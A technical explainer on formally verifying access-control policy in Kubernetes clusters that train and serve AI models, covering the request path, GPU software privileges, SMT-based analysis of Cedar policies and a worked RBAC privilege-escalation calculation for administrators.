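# Verifying access-control policy in Kubernetes clusters that run AI workloads

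## How Kubernetes controls access, and what AI workloads add

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across a group of machines, called a cluster. Users package each program with the files it needs in a container. Kubernetes assigns each container to a machine, restarts containers that fail and connects them over a network. Google released it in 2014, and AI companies now use it to train and serve models. In *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), OpenAI reported running single clusters of 7,500 machines for models such as GPT-3 and DALL·E. The current version is 1.37, announced on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026). Version 1.38 is due on 16 December 2026, according to the Kubernetes release calendar.

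Many people and programs share a Kubernetes cluster, so its administrators need rules about who may do what. They write most of these rules in short, structured files that name users, actions and network destinations. Because the files have a defined meaning, a program can translate them into logic and search for a counterexample, a specific request that the rules allow but the administrators meant to forbid. This kind of verification checks only the rules, not whether the running cluster follows them. Understanding both the rules and how the cluster applies them requires some idea of how Kubernetes handles a request.

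### Objects and components

Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a set of worker machines, called nodes, and a control plane that manages them. Nodes run pods, each made up of one or more containers that Kubernetes schedules together on one machine. Every pod belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster that a company might give to one team or project. Pods and namespaces also have labels, which are key-value pairs such as `role=trainer`, and many rules select their targets by label. Anyone who can change a pod's labels can therefore change which of those rules apply to it.

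A pod that needs to call Kubernetes uses a service account, an identity for programs. The call goes to the API server, which handles every ordinary change to the cluster. The cluster also has etcd (the database that holds every object), the scheduler (which assigns pods to nodes) and the controllers. A controller is a loop that compares the stored objects with what is running and creates or deletes things until the two agree. On each node, an agent called the kubelet starts the containers and reports their state.

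### One request, from submission to running pods

Suppose a researcher, Ana, wants to train a model with eight pods that work as one job. She writes a Job object for the namespace `training` and sends it to the API server. According to the Kubernetes guide to API access, the server then authenticates Ana, authorizes her request, applies admission control, validates the object, and stores it.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The API server tries each method its administrators have configured, such as client certificates or tokens, until one succeeds, and it rejects the request if none does. The successful method gives the server a username and sometimes a list of groups. Kubernetes keeps no objects for human users, so the names come from elsewhere, usually the company's identity system. A program that reads only the cluster's objects therefore cannot tell who belongs to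 a group such as `researchers`.

Authorization looks for a rule that permits the user to perform the requested action on the object. Under role-based access control (RBAC), Ana's request passes if a role permits creating Jobs in `training` and a binding gives that role to her or her group. A cluster can run other authorization modules alongside RBAC, and approval from any one of them is enough, so proving that no RBAC role lets Ana create a Job does not prove that the cluster will refuse her.

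Neither authentication nor authorization examines the contents of the Job. A role can let Ana create Jobs, but it cannot limit her to Jobs that run without root access to the node. Admission control can enforce that limit because it reads the whole object and can reject or edit it. Unlike authorization, where one matching grant is enough to allow a request, admission control blocks a request if any check rejects it. Admission control also skips requests that only read, so only authorization can keep Ana from reading a stored password.

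Admission services can edit submitted objects, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's 2021 clusters reserved nodes for research teams by marking them with taints, which keep out any pod that lacks a matching toleration. When a researcher submitted a job, an admission service added the toleration for that person's team. The stored object therefore differed from the submitted one, and a check of only the files in the researchers' code repository would have missed the added toleration.

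The API server checks that the Job is valid, then stores it in etcd. Role bindings, network policies and most admission policies are also objects submitted through the same route, so anyone with permission to change them can change the access rules. Kubernetes 1.37 partly addresses this with a beta feature that lets administrators load admission policies from files on the API server's disk. These policies can protect the ones stored as objects.

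Nothing is running yet. The Job controller picks up the stored Job and creates its pods. In 1.37, it also creates a PodGroup, an object that makes the scheduler treat the pods as one unit (Kubernetes, 2026). Each object is created through a new request to the API server, which goes through authorization and admission again, this time under the controller's identity. Because Ana can create Jobs, she can cause pods to be created even if her role doesn't mention pods. Any admission rule about pods therefore has to apply when the controller submits them.

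The scheduler then looks for nodes with enough free capacity. By default it places pods one at a time, so if two training experiments each need the whole cluster, each may get half of it and neither can start. Gang scheduling, now in beta, prevents this by placing all eight of Ana's pods or none. The rules at this stage (taints, priorities, placement constraints) mostly concern capacity, but they also determine which workloads share a machine.

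The last stage is the node, where the kubelet has the containers started and the CNI plugin, the node's network software, connects the pod. NetworkPolicy takes effect only at this stage. By default, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod may open any outbound connection and accept any inbound one. Once a policy selects the pod for inbound or outbound traffic, only the connections listed in such policies can go through in that direction. The API server stores these policies but never handles the traffic. If code in one of Ana's pods calls the API server, that request follows the same path from authentication onward, using the pod's service account.

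### What an AI cluster contains

AI workloads add components to a cluster, starting with the software that manages GPUs. GPU vendors supply a device plugin, a program on each node that tells the kubelet how many GPUs there are and prepares them for containers. The plugin needs access to a directory that ordinary containers cannot reach, so Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* requires it to run in a privileged security context, which gives a container roughly the powers of the node's root user. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs drivers, the plugin and related tools across a cluster, needs more access. Several of its parts run privileged and also share the node's process and inter-process communication namespaces, because they load kernel modules, restart system services and access the host's file system. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* advises giving only administrators access to the Operator's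 Kubernetes namespace.

An AI cluster of this kind cannot ban all privileged pods, which would be the simplest admission policy. It needs an exception, and much then depends on who can create pods that qualify for it. Flaws in the privileged software also matter more. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's July record of a race condition in NVIDIA's container toolkit. The flaw, rated 8.5 out of 10 for severity, might let an attacker run code and gain privileges. It affected GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1.

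GPU software also changes what workloads can reach, sometimes from one minor release to the next. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* contain three cases from 2026:

- Version 26.3.2 added an option to attach pod labels to GPU metrics. Switching it on makes the Operator create a role that lets the metrics exporter read pods across the whole cluster, so a monitoring setting changes the RBAC policy.
- Version 26.3.3 fixed a regression that had put all of a node's devices for direct memory access over the network into GPU containers, exposing network interfaces that the workloads were not supposed to have. No role binding or NetworkPolicy records which devices a container receives.
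- As of 26.3.1, pods that requested GPUs could not use Kubernetes user namespaces, which map a container's root user to an unprivileged user on the node. An admission rule that required them everywhere would have shut out the training jobs.

Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer alternative to device plugins, lets a vendor's driver meet ordinary GPU requests without a separate plugin. This capability became stable in Kubernetes 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). The driver still has to prepare hardware on the node, so the question of what privileges it needs remains.

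Besides the built-in Job controller, many clusters run the job schedulers JobSet, for training, or LeaderWorkerSet, for serving models too large for one machine. Each needs a service account that can create workloads in every namespace it serves, which gives that account broader permissions than any single researcher's.

AI workloads can read data from shared file systems or from cloud blob storage. The drivers that mount shared file systems run on the nodes, usually with high privilege. OpenAI's jobs in 2021 mostly used blob storage, and streamed in pieces of a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). The cloud provider's access controls determine who can read blob storage, so an analysis of the cluster's role bindings will miss those permissions.

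The remaining workloads differ mainly in whose input they handle. Dataset workers open files that outsiders may have written. SecurityBrief UK reported that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began on one of these workers. Inference servers hold a copy of a model's weights while answering user requests. A notebook lets a person run commands interactively inside a pod, with the permissions of the pod's service account.

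AI workloads also include sandboxes for code that a model writes and runs, either as an agent or during reinforcement learning. An ordinary container shares the node's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. Two common alternatives separate containers from the node's kernel. gVisor handles a container's system calls in a separate kernel that runs as a normal program, and Kata Containers gives each pod a small virtual machine. Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox project defines a standard object for these workloads and leaves the isolation itself to such runtimes. It was built partly to support code that agents generate and execute autonomously (Kubernetes, 2026). An admission policy can require a particular runtime because the choice is a field in the pod, but no policy check can establish how well that runtime isolates the code.

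### What OpenAI declared in 2024

An attacker in such a cluster could want the model weights, the training data, the GPUs (to run work at someone else's expense) or credentials such as service account tokens and cloud keys, which often give access to the rest. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives priority to protecting unreleased weights and describes how the company combined the controls above on its clusters in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

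OpenAI's RBAC policies followed least privilege, giving each identity only the permissions its work required. Admission policies set a baseline for every workload and limited container privileges and network access. Network policies blocked outbound connections except to destinations on an egress allowlist, which OpenAI kept short by reaching cloud services over private links where it could. This was a marked change from 2021, when the company worried that its researchers might overload outside websites by downloading datasets and software packages. Some higher-risk tasks ran under gVisor. Access to storage that held sensitive weights required approval from several people, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them.

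The post is an outline and omits most of the details a verifier would want, including the roles, the length of the allowlist, and the workloads exempt from the baseline. OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes allowed exceptions and used other controls to compensate. It also described automated checks that enforced the expected configuration on every infrastructure change, usually several times a day. Those checks guard against drift from the planned configuration but do not show that the plan is sound.

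The outline is also out of date. In August 2026, after what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described new requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Any workload that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code must now use a stronger sandbox, whereas the 2024 text mentioned gVisor only for some tasks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut standing privileges and redesigned its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself provide a route to the internet.

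### Declared and enforced policy

The rules in a cluster's configuration objects are its declared policy. What the running cluster actually permits and blocks is its enforced policy. A small NetworkPolicy shows how the two can part:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: trainers-stay-inside
  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
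```

The empty selector matches every pod in `training`. The last line applies the policy to their outbound connections, and because the policy lists no permitted destinations, it permits none. Under the declared policy, Ana's eight pods cannot open connections beyond their own nodes.

If the cluster's CNI plugin does not support NetworkPolicy, however, the API server still accepts the object, stores it and returns it on request. The object has no effect on traffic, as the Kubernetes documentation warns, so Ana's pods can connect to any address that the surrounding network allows. A solver that reads the object will still prove that the pods cannot make the connections the policy forbids, because its proof is about the declared policy.

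## Turning an access policy into a formula that a machine can check

Mathematically, an access policy is a function P(r, s) that takes a request r and the cluster's state s and returns true to allow the request or false to deny it. For Ana's Job, r holds her username and groups, the action `create`, the object type and the namespace `training`. The state s holds any other facts the rules depend on, such as the labels on a namespace.

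An ordinary test picks one request and one state and checks the answer. A solver leaves both unknown and searches for values that make a formula true. Administrators therefore phrase each question so that a solution is the thing they want to find or rule out:

| Question | Formula to solve | What it means if there is no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Can the policy allow a forbidden request? | P(r, s) ∧ F(r, s) | The policy blocks everything in F |
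| Does policy A permit anything that B does not? | A(r, s) ∧ ¬B(r, s) | B permits everything that A permits |
| Are A and B equivalent? | A(r, s) ≠ B(r, s) | They always give the same decision |
| Is rule k redundant? | P(r, s) ≠ P₋ₖ(r, s) | Removing rule k changes nothing |

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". F(r, s) is true for requests the administrators want to forbid, and P₋ₖ is the policy without rule k.

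Only the first question needs F, a separate statement of what the policy is meant to do. The others compare two policies, so a team can ask them about every proposed change without first writing F. F can itself be a policy, and *AutoCedar* (2026) uses this approach to check policies written by language models.

A proof can still miss a danger if the intent is defined too narrowly. *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations*, by CNCF TAG Security, a security group at the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gives the example of a storage bucket whose formally verified policy restricts access to the data, but someone has put the access token in a public code repository.

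Administrators also have to decide how much of the state to leave open. If they fix s to the cluster's current state, the result may no longer hold as soon as someone changes a label. Leaving s open keeps the result valid after such changes, but the solver may return a counterexample from a state that the cluster would never reach.

### A difference worked by hand

Suppose Ana's company keeps model checkpoints in an internal store and controls who can read them with a rule in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS):

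```
// Version 1
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when {
  principal == resource.owner ||
  (principal in resource.team && !resource.confidential)
};
```

Owners can read their own checkpoints, and team members can read any of the team's checkpoints that are not confidential. An engineer finds the condition hard to follow and splits it in two:

```
// Version 2
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
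when { principal == resource.owner || principal in resource.team };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.confidential };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. Let o mean that the requester owns the checkpoint, t that the requester is on its team, and c that the checkpoint is confidential. Version 1 allows a read when o ∨ (t ∧ ¬c) is true, where ∨ means "or". Version 2 allows it when (o ∨ t) ∧ ¬c is true. The requests that only version 1 allows are the solutions of:

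[o ∨ (t ∧ ¬c)] ∧ ¬[(o ∨ t) ∧ ¬c]

The second half holds only if the checkpoint is confidential or the requester is neither an owner nor a team member. Version 1 denies requesters who are neither, so the checkpoint must be confidential. Version 1 lets only owners read confidential checkpoints, so the whole formula reduces to o ∧ c. One counterexample is Ana's request to read `run-41`, a confidential checkpoint she owns, which version 1 allows and version 2 denies.

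The formula for requests that version 2 allows and version 1 denies has no solution, because version 1 also lets owners and team members read anything that is not confidential. Version 2 is therefore strictly narrower. A few sensible tests could easily have missed this, because both versions let an owner read an ordinary checkpoint and stop a teammate from reading a confidential one.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows the same mistake in a photo-sharing app, where a new `forbid` rule locked owners out of their private photos. The analysis tool reported that the new policy was less permissive. AWS then replaced the `forbid` rule with an exception in the second of two `permit` rules, leaving the owners' rule unchanged. The tool proved the two versions equivalent. The same repair would work for the checkpoints.

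### Sound, complete and decidable

How far an administrator can trust such a tool depends on whether its analysis is sound and complete. An analysis is sound if every property it reports as true holds for all the requests and states in its model. An unsound tool can miss a hole in the policy. An analysis is complete if every violation it reports can happen in its model. Without completeness, a tool raises false alarms, which people may learn to ignore. It is easy to achieve only one of these properties, since a tool that always reports a violation is sound and one that never does is complete.

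A class of questions is decidable if some procedure answers every one of them correctly in a finite time, though that time may be too long to be useful. If a class is undecidable, any tool that never gives a wrong answer will sometimes run forever or give up.

### Four methods compared

CNCF TAG Security describes choosing a method as a trade-off between how expressive the logic is and how much of the work a machine can do. Its comparison leaves out database-style queries, which are the simplest to run.

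| Method | Input | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog or Prolog query | Rules and a list of known facts | Every answer that follows from those facts | Says nothing about other facts |
| SMT solving | A formula with the request and state left unknown | A proof for all cases in the model, or a counterexample | Writing a faithful translation; some formulas take too long |
| Model checking | A set of states, the steps between them and a property | A proof for every reachable state, or a path to a violation | The number of states can multiply with each new variable |
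| Interactive proof | Definitions, a theorem and a proof that software checks | The theorem, which can be very general | Writing the proof |

A Datalog program derives everything that follows from its facts and rules. For example, its facts might be that Ana belongs to `researchers` and that `researchers` may create Jobs in `training`, and its rule might be that members inherit their group's permissions. The program can then list everyone who may create Jobs in `training`, including Ana. Prolog is similar, but a Prolog program can loop forever. Both languages work well for finding out who has access now.

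Datalog is much less suited to comparing two policies in general. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the equivalence of two Datalog programs is undecidable. This would make it hard to build a precise analyser for Rego, a Datalog-based language that Kubernetes clusters can use for admission checks.

SAT solvers handle only true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers extend them to strings, numbers, sets and other data. Researchers used SAT solvers to analyze access policies well before Cedar. Hughes and Bultan translated part of XACML, an older policy standard, into Boolean formulas, although Cutler and colleagues describe that encoding as neither sound nor complete.

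In *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023) present a small case study of roles in Google Cloud. They defined Google's members, roles, permissions and resources formally, then wrote a two-state model for the NuSMV model checker. Access rules move the model between the two states, Grant and Deny. They wrote properties of the form AG(c → AF d), which means that whenever condition c holds, every path eventually leads to decision d.

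They tried this on three examples from Google's documentation, covering a messaging service, file storage and virtual machines. In the first, Alice can publish to one message topic. NuSMV rejected the property that she can publish to the project containing it, because Google passes permissions down its hierarchy but not up. In the second, members of a group can upload files to a shared bucket, and NuSMV rejected the property that they can delete those files.

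The study shows that the translation is possible, but its examples are too small to show much more. The role assignments never change, so the temporal operators add little to what a single formula could express. The researchers also wrote the inherited permissions into the model by hand, and NuSMV could not have caught a mistake in that step.

Their test for denial is also weak. They checked whether a request always leads to Grant and took a failure as evidence that the user has no access. In general, such a failure shows only that some path does not lead to Grant. To prove that no path leads to Grant, an administrator has to specify the denial itself as the property to check. Model checking is more useful when access changes over time, for example when one permission lets its holder grant other permissions.

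### How Cedar becomes a formula

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its analysis could be sound, complete and decidable, and they know of no earlier authorization language that achieved all three. A Cedar rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that can limit who does what to which resource, and optional conditions. Users, teams and resources are entities, which can have attributes and belong to other entities. A schema declares the entity types and the actions that apply to them. The collection of entities corresponds to s in P(r, s).

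The order of the rules doesn't affect a decision, but errors can. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule if it tries to read an attribute that the resource lacks. A misspelt attribute in a `forbid` rule could therefore silently remove a prohibition. Cedar's validator catches this by checking rules against the schema. The analysis relies on that check because its translation covers only correctly typed rules.

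The translator, which Cedar's developers call a symbolic compiler, starts with the types. Booleans and strings become the solver's own Booleans and strings, and integers become 64-bit numbers. An entity becomes a small data structure containing its ID. An attribute that may be missing becomes an optional value, so the formula can represent its absence.

The request then becomes a set of unknown constants. The entities become uninterpreted functions, for which the solver knows only the types of the input and output. One such function gives a checkpoint's attributes, and another gives all the teams to which a user belongs. Since the solver can choose any values for them, they stand for every collection of entities that fits the schema. A simplified query for the two checkpoint policies looks like this:

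```
(declare-const principal User)
(declare-const resource Checkpoint)
(declare-fun attrs (Checkpoint) CheckpointAttrs)
(declare-fun teams (User) (Set Team))

(define-fun o () Bool (= principal (owner (attrs resource))))
(define-fun t () Bool (set.member (team (attrs resource)) (teams principal)))
(define-fun c () Bool (confidential (attrs resource)))

(assert (or o (and t (not c))))          ; version 1 allows
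(assert (not (and (or o t) (not c))))    ; version 2 does not
```

The solver finds the query satisfiable and returns values for the unknowns. Cedar's tools turn those values back into a request and a set of entities, such as Ana, `run-41` and its attributes.

Cedar's entity hierarchy makes this translation harder. Cedar does not allow cycles, but a solver that can choose any function could make team A a member of team B and B a member of A. It might then report a violation that no real set of teams could produce, making the analysis incomplete. A formula stating that no team is its own ancestor would rule out these cycles, but it needs a quantifier ("for every team"). Cutler and colleagues found that such quantifiers made the encoding undecidable, leading to timeouts or answers of "unknown".

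They solved the problem by looking at which entities a rule can use. Cedar has no general loops or recursive functions, so each rule can refer to only a finite number of entities, and the compiler can list them from the rule's text. In the checkpoint example, these entities include the requester, the checkpoint, its owner and its team. The compiler states the hierarchy constraints for those entities alone, without quantifiers, because the solver's choices for other entities cannot affect the decision.

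Cedar's other limits also help. A policy can multiply an integer only by a constant, string matching is basic, and the compiler determines the type of every value in advance. Cedar therefore cannot express some rules that Rego can, including those that search through data recursively.

The result also depends on the schema. Cutler and colleagues replaced one rule covering a list of GitHub actions with a separate rule for each action. The two versions were equivalent, but only because none of those actions contained others. When they added a child action to the schema, the versions were no longer equivalent, even though neither had changed. Teams therefore need to rerun the analysis when the schema changes.

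### Speed and trust

In 2024, Cutler and colleagues tested refactorings of three example applications, modelled on GitHub, Google Drive and a to-do list. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The deliberately broken versions took a little longer, up to about 134 milliseconds for the to-do list.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives newer figures for eight example applications. A typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. Checking a whole application took up to 448 queries and at most seven seconds, with some checks finishing in under a second. In three of the eight applications, the tool found rules that were redundant or that other rules made pointless. This is fast enough to check every proposed change, but the largest application had only 15 policies, so the timings are weak evidence about an organisation with thousands.

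Torlak's main contribution is a stronger guarantee of correctness. The 2024 work proved the translation correct only on paper, while SymCert has proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, for both the translation and the step that converts a solver's answer into a valid counterexample. The second step is difficult because the solver assigns attributes to infinitely many possible entities, but a real counterexample must be finite.

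The proofs took 505 person-hours, compared with 158 for the code. After that, Torlak could write five analyses in under an hour and prove them correct in another seven hours. They check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy implies another, whether two are equivalent, and whether two never permit the same request. Interactive proof is worth the effort here because one long proof about the tool covers every policy that people later check with it.

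Some parts remain unproved. Torlak's theorems assume that the SMT solver is correct. Production Cedar is also a separate Rust program, which developers compare with the Lean version on millions of random inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while writing proofs and another 21 through testing. Six of the 21 were disagreements between the production authorizer and its Lean model.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which presents a rival approach, argues that Cedar still requires trust, but in a different place. This is a fair criticism of AWS's claim that analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production", because the proof covers the Lean model, and the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing. Still, for most administrators, a mismatch that millions of random tests missed is probably a smaller worry than a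 mistake in their own rules.

### Zelkova

AWS was already using SMT solvers before Cedar. Its tool Zelkova translates policies in AWS's access language into formulas about strings, regular expressions and fixed-size numbers, and checks, for example, whether a storage bucket is open to the public. Torlak reports that it runs a billion times a day. CNCF TAG Security notes that users can state the property they want in the policy language itself, so they don't have to learn a logic.

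Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. Its policy language is simpler than Cedar's, with no entity hierarchy or user-defined types, but its text patterns are hard to analyse. Checking policies with wildcards is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking has still proved practical, but AWS found that a small change in how it wrote a formula could turn a quick check into one that never finished.

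### Cedar in a Kubernetes cluster

*Cedar for Kubernetes* (Hausler, 2024) announced an open-source project that lets Cedar serve as one of a cluster's authorization modules. The project converts authorization queries and admission requests into a form that Cedar can evaluate, so administrators can write both kinds of rule in one language. Hausler warned of limitations and hoped to change Kubernetes itself to remove some of them. The project is still an add-on separate from Kubernetes, and is now among Cedar's public repositories, which describe it as showing how administrators could adopt a unified language.

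A proof about only the Cedar rules or only the RBAC rules does not cover the whole cluster. The order of the authorization modules also matters, because Kubernetes checks them in turn and stops at the first one that allows or denies the request. If RBAC comes first and allows the request, the API server never calls Cedar's authorizer, so a `forbid` rule there has no effect.

*KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) proposed letting authorization depend on an object's contents. An authorizer could give a conditional answer, such as allowing access to a secret only if the secret is of a certain type. In March, *SIG Auth* (Láznička and Käldström, 2026) reported that the project had accepted the proposal and that implementation was under way. Kubernetes' draft documentation for version 1.37 lists conditional authorization as an alpha feature, switched off by default.

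Upbound, Käldström's company, has its own Cedar authorizer that uses this mechanism. In slides signed luxas.dev, Käldström presents it as a proof of concept and says that plain RBAC is probably the best option for 90% of uses. Later slides from luxas.dev suggest letting administrators keep writing RBAC and translating it into a shared form that an SMT solver can analyse, so that clusters that use plain RBAC could be checked too.

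## Verifying role bindings: what an identity can do and what it can gain

RBAC is a much smaller language than Cedar, so a program can work out exactly which requests a set of roles and bindings allows. But those requests can understate an identity's power, because some permissions let their holder obtain others. For example, an account that can only create pods may in practice control the whole cluster. A useful check therefore finds what each identity can do directly, then what it could gain by using those permissions.

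### How a request matches a role

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes four kinds of object. A Role contains rules for one namespace, while a ClusterRole contains rules but belongs to no namespace. A RoleBinding or ClusterRoleBinding gives a role to a list of subjects, which can be users, groups or service accounts. Ana's role in `training` might contain these rules:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
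  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["configmaps"]
  resourceNames: ["run-settings"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Each rule lists API groups (families of object types), resources (the types themselves) and verbs (the actions). The optional `resourceNames` field limits a rule to particular objects. The first rule lets Ana create and read Jobs, and the second lets her read one ConfigMap, an object that holds settings.

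RBAC allows a request r if some binding b, and some rule ρ in the role it refers to, make this formula true:

Direct(r, s) = ∃b ∃ρ [Subject(b, r) ∧ Scope(b, r) ∧ Match(ρ, r)]

Subject is true if b lists the requester's username or one of the requester's groups. Scope is true if b is a ClusterRoleBinding, or a RoleBinding in the namespace of the request. Match compares the remaining fields:

Match(ρ, r) = verb(r) ∈ verbs(ρ) ∧ apiGroup(r) ∈ apiGroups(ρ) ∧ resource(r) ∈ resources(ρ) ∧ [names(ρ) = ∅ ∨ name(r) ∈ names(ρ)]

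An asterisk in the list of verbs, API groups or resources matches anything.

RBAC has no deny rules, so no binding can revoke a permission that another grants. Käldström and Hausler (2025), in *Tools and Strategies for Making the Most of Kubernetes Access Control*, draw this structure as an OR over bindings and rules, with an AND over the fields of each rule. The formula does not depend on the labels or contents of other objects. Käldström treats this as a requirement for any Kubernetes authorizer, so that the same request metadata and stored policy always produce the same decision. For RBAC, the state s therefore contains only roles and bindings.

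Direct questions therefore take little computation to answer. All the values that no rule mentions behave alike, so one invented value can stand for them all. A program can then try every combination of verb, API group, resource, namespace and name. Because the number of fields is fixed, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the size of the policy.

### Details that a translation can get wrong

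The binding determines the scope of a grant. If a RoleBinding in `training` refers to a ClusterRole that permits reading secrets, its subjects can read secrets only in `training`. A ClusterRoleBinding to the same ClusterRole lets its subjects read secrets in every namespace. Kubernetes treats a request about a namespace object as a request in that namespace, so a RoleBinding in `training` can let someone edit the labels of `training`.

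A rule cannot restrict the creation of Jobs to certain names, because the API server may not know a new object's name when it authorizes the request. A rule can restrict listing by name, but it then permits only requests that ask for that one name. Subresources need their own entries. Permission on `pods` does not include `pods/log`, which covers a pod's logs, or `pods/exec`, which covers running commands in it.

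Wildcards also cover types, subresources and verbs that do not exist yet. If a team installs new GPU software that adds its own object types, anyone with a wildcard on all API groups and resources can use those types immediately. A proof based on the earlier list of types does not cover this access.

Aggregated ClusterRoles cause a similar problem. Each one specifies a label selector instead of rules, and a controller fills in the rules from every ClusterRole with matching labels. The default roles `admin`, `edit` and `view` work this way, so installing a training framework can widen the `edit` role for everyone who holds it without changing any binding. A checker that reads files from a code repository will find an empty list of rules unless it repeats the controller's work.

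Each time the API server starts, it also adds back any permissions or subjects missing from its default roles and bindings. An administrator who removes permissions from a default role has to turn this off with an annotation, or the permissions will return after a restart.

### Permissions that lead to others

Ana's role says nothing about secrets. But she can create Jobs, and the pods from a Job can run as any service account in the namespace. If one of those accounts can read secrets, so can Ana's code. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists this and other permissions that yield further access:

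| Permission | What its holder can gain |
|---|---|
| Create pods, or objects such as Jobs that create pods | The permissions of every service account in the namespace, and the secrets that pods there can mount |
| Get, list or watch secrets | The contents of the secrets, including any stored service account tokens |
| Create `serviceaccounts/token` | The permissions of the accounts whose tokens it can request |
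| `impersonate` | The permissions of another user, group or service account |
| `bind` on a role, with permission to create bindings | The permissions in that role |
| `escalate`, with permission to edit a role | Any permission, within the scope of that role's bindings |
| Create and approve client certificate requests | The identity of a user with almost any name |
| Create persistent volumes | Files on a node's disk, which may include other containers' data |
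| `nodes/proxy` | Commands in every pod on the node, without admission checks or audit records |

Some of these permissions look harmless in a review. Listing secrets returns their contents as well as their names. Even the `get` verb on `nodes/proxy` is enough to run commands. Monitoring tools used to need that permission for routine work, but Kubernetes 1.36 made narrower kubelet permissions stable (Kubernetes, 2026).

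The default `edit` role illustrates the gap between direct and gained access. An identity with this role cannot view or change roles and bindings, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, it can gain the access of any service account in its namespace because it can read secrets and run pods. The `view` role excludes secrets for this reason. A company that gives its researchers `edit` in a shared namespace has in effect given them the access of every service account there.

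Kubernetes prevents people from using roles and bindings to grant permissions they don't already hold, unless they have `escalate` or `bind`. If Ana could create roles but not read secrets, the API server would reject any role she wrote that included reading secrets. To bind a role, she must likewise already hold every permission in it, at the same scope.

Impersonation has recently become harder to model. An account with the original `impersonate` verb can do everything that the impersonated user can. The newer constrained impersonation requires one permission to take on a certain identity and another to perform certain actions while doing so. For example, a controller can be limited to listing pods in one namespace when it impersonates a user. The API server checks the new permissions first and then falls back to the old verb, so a checker has to model both. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*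 lists the feature as beta and on by default since version 1.36, and *KEP-5284* (2025) lists version 1.38 as the target for making it stable.

### Effective permissions as a fixed point

Gained permissions can lead to still more, so a checker has to apply the rules repeatedly. Let D(i) be everything that identity i can do directly, and let X(i) be the permissions found for i so far. Write Act(i, X) for the identities that i can act as by using X(i), and Grant(i, X) for the permissions it can give itself through `bind` or `escalate`. One round of the calculation is then:

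F(X)(i) = D(i) ∪ Grant(i, X) ∪ ⋃ { X(j) : j ∈ Act(i, X) }

The calculation starts with X₀ = D and continues with X₁ = F(X₀), X₂ = F(X₁) and so on, until a round adds nothing. The result satisfies X = F(X), which makes it a fixed point. (Constrained impersonation needs a small change: i receives only those permissions of j that it may use while impersonating j.)

An identity's effective permissions are its permissions in the *least* fixed point, the smallest assignment that satisfies the equation. Larger assignments can satisfy it too. Suppose two accounts can each act as the other, and neither can delete nodes. An assignment that gives both accounts that permission still satisfies the equation, because each would get it from the other, but no sequence of real requests would produce it. A Datalog program avoids such circular results and computes the least fixed point by starting from D and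 adding only what the rules derive.

In this invented example, an AI cluster has three relevant service accounts. Notebooks run as `notebook` in the namespace `research` and start experiments by creating pods there. The account `gpu-test`, also in `research`, starts diagnostic pods in `gpu-system`, where the GPU software is installed. The GPU operator runs in `gpu-system` as `gpu-operator`. It labels nodes. It also installs components that need their own roles, so it can create ClusterRoleBindings and has `bind` on every ClusterRole. We assume that the admission policies accept all the pods involved.

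| Account | Direct permissions | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notebook` | Create pods in `research` | Also create pods in `gpu-system` | Everything |
| `gpu-test` | Create pods in `gpu-system` | Also label nodes, create ClusterRoleBindings and bind any ClusterRole | Everything |
| `gpu-operator` | Label nodes, create ClusterRoleBindings, bind any ClusterRole | Everything | Everything |

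In the first round, `notebook` gains the direct permissions of `gpu-test`, because it can create pods that run as that account. In the same way, `gpu-test` gains those of `gpu-operator`. `gpu-operator` can bind the built-in `cluster-admin` role to itself, which gives it every permission. In the second round, `notebook` can use the pod permission it gained in `gpu-system` to act as `gpu-operator`, so it also gets every permission. A third round adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

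A solver given only the direct relation would prove that `notebook` cannot create a ClusterRoleBinding. The proof would be correct but would give administrators little reassurance, because a notebook runs whatever its user types, including commands that gain the permission indirectly. None of the three grants looks unreasonable by itself. `gpu-test` serves a sensible purpose, and somebody probably put it in `research` because the researchers wrote it.

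Moving `gpu-test` to its own namespace stops `notebook` from using it to gain more permissions. When the administrators repeat the calculation, they find that `notebook` can only create pods in `research`. `gpu-test` can still gain every permission, so they should also use `resourceNames` to limit the operator's `bind` permission to the roles it installs.

The calculation overstates access if an admission policy would reject one of the pods, for example because the policy restricts which service accounts pods may use. It understates access if the list of gain rules is incomplete, which is the more dangerous error.

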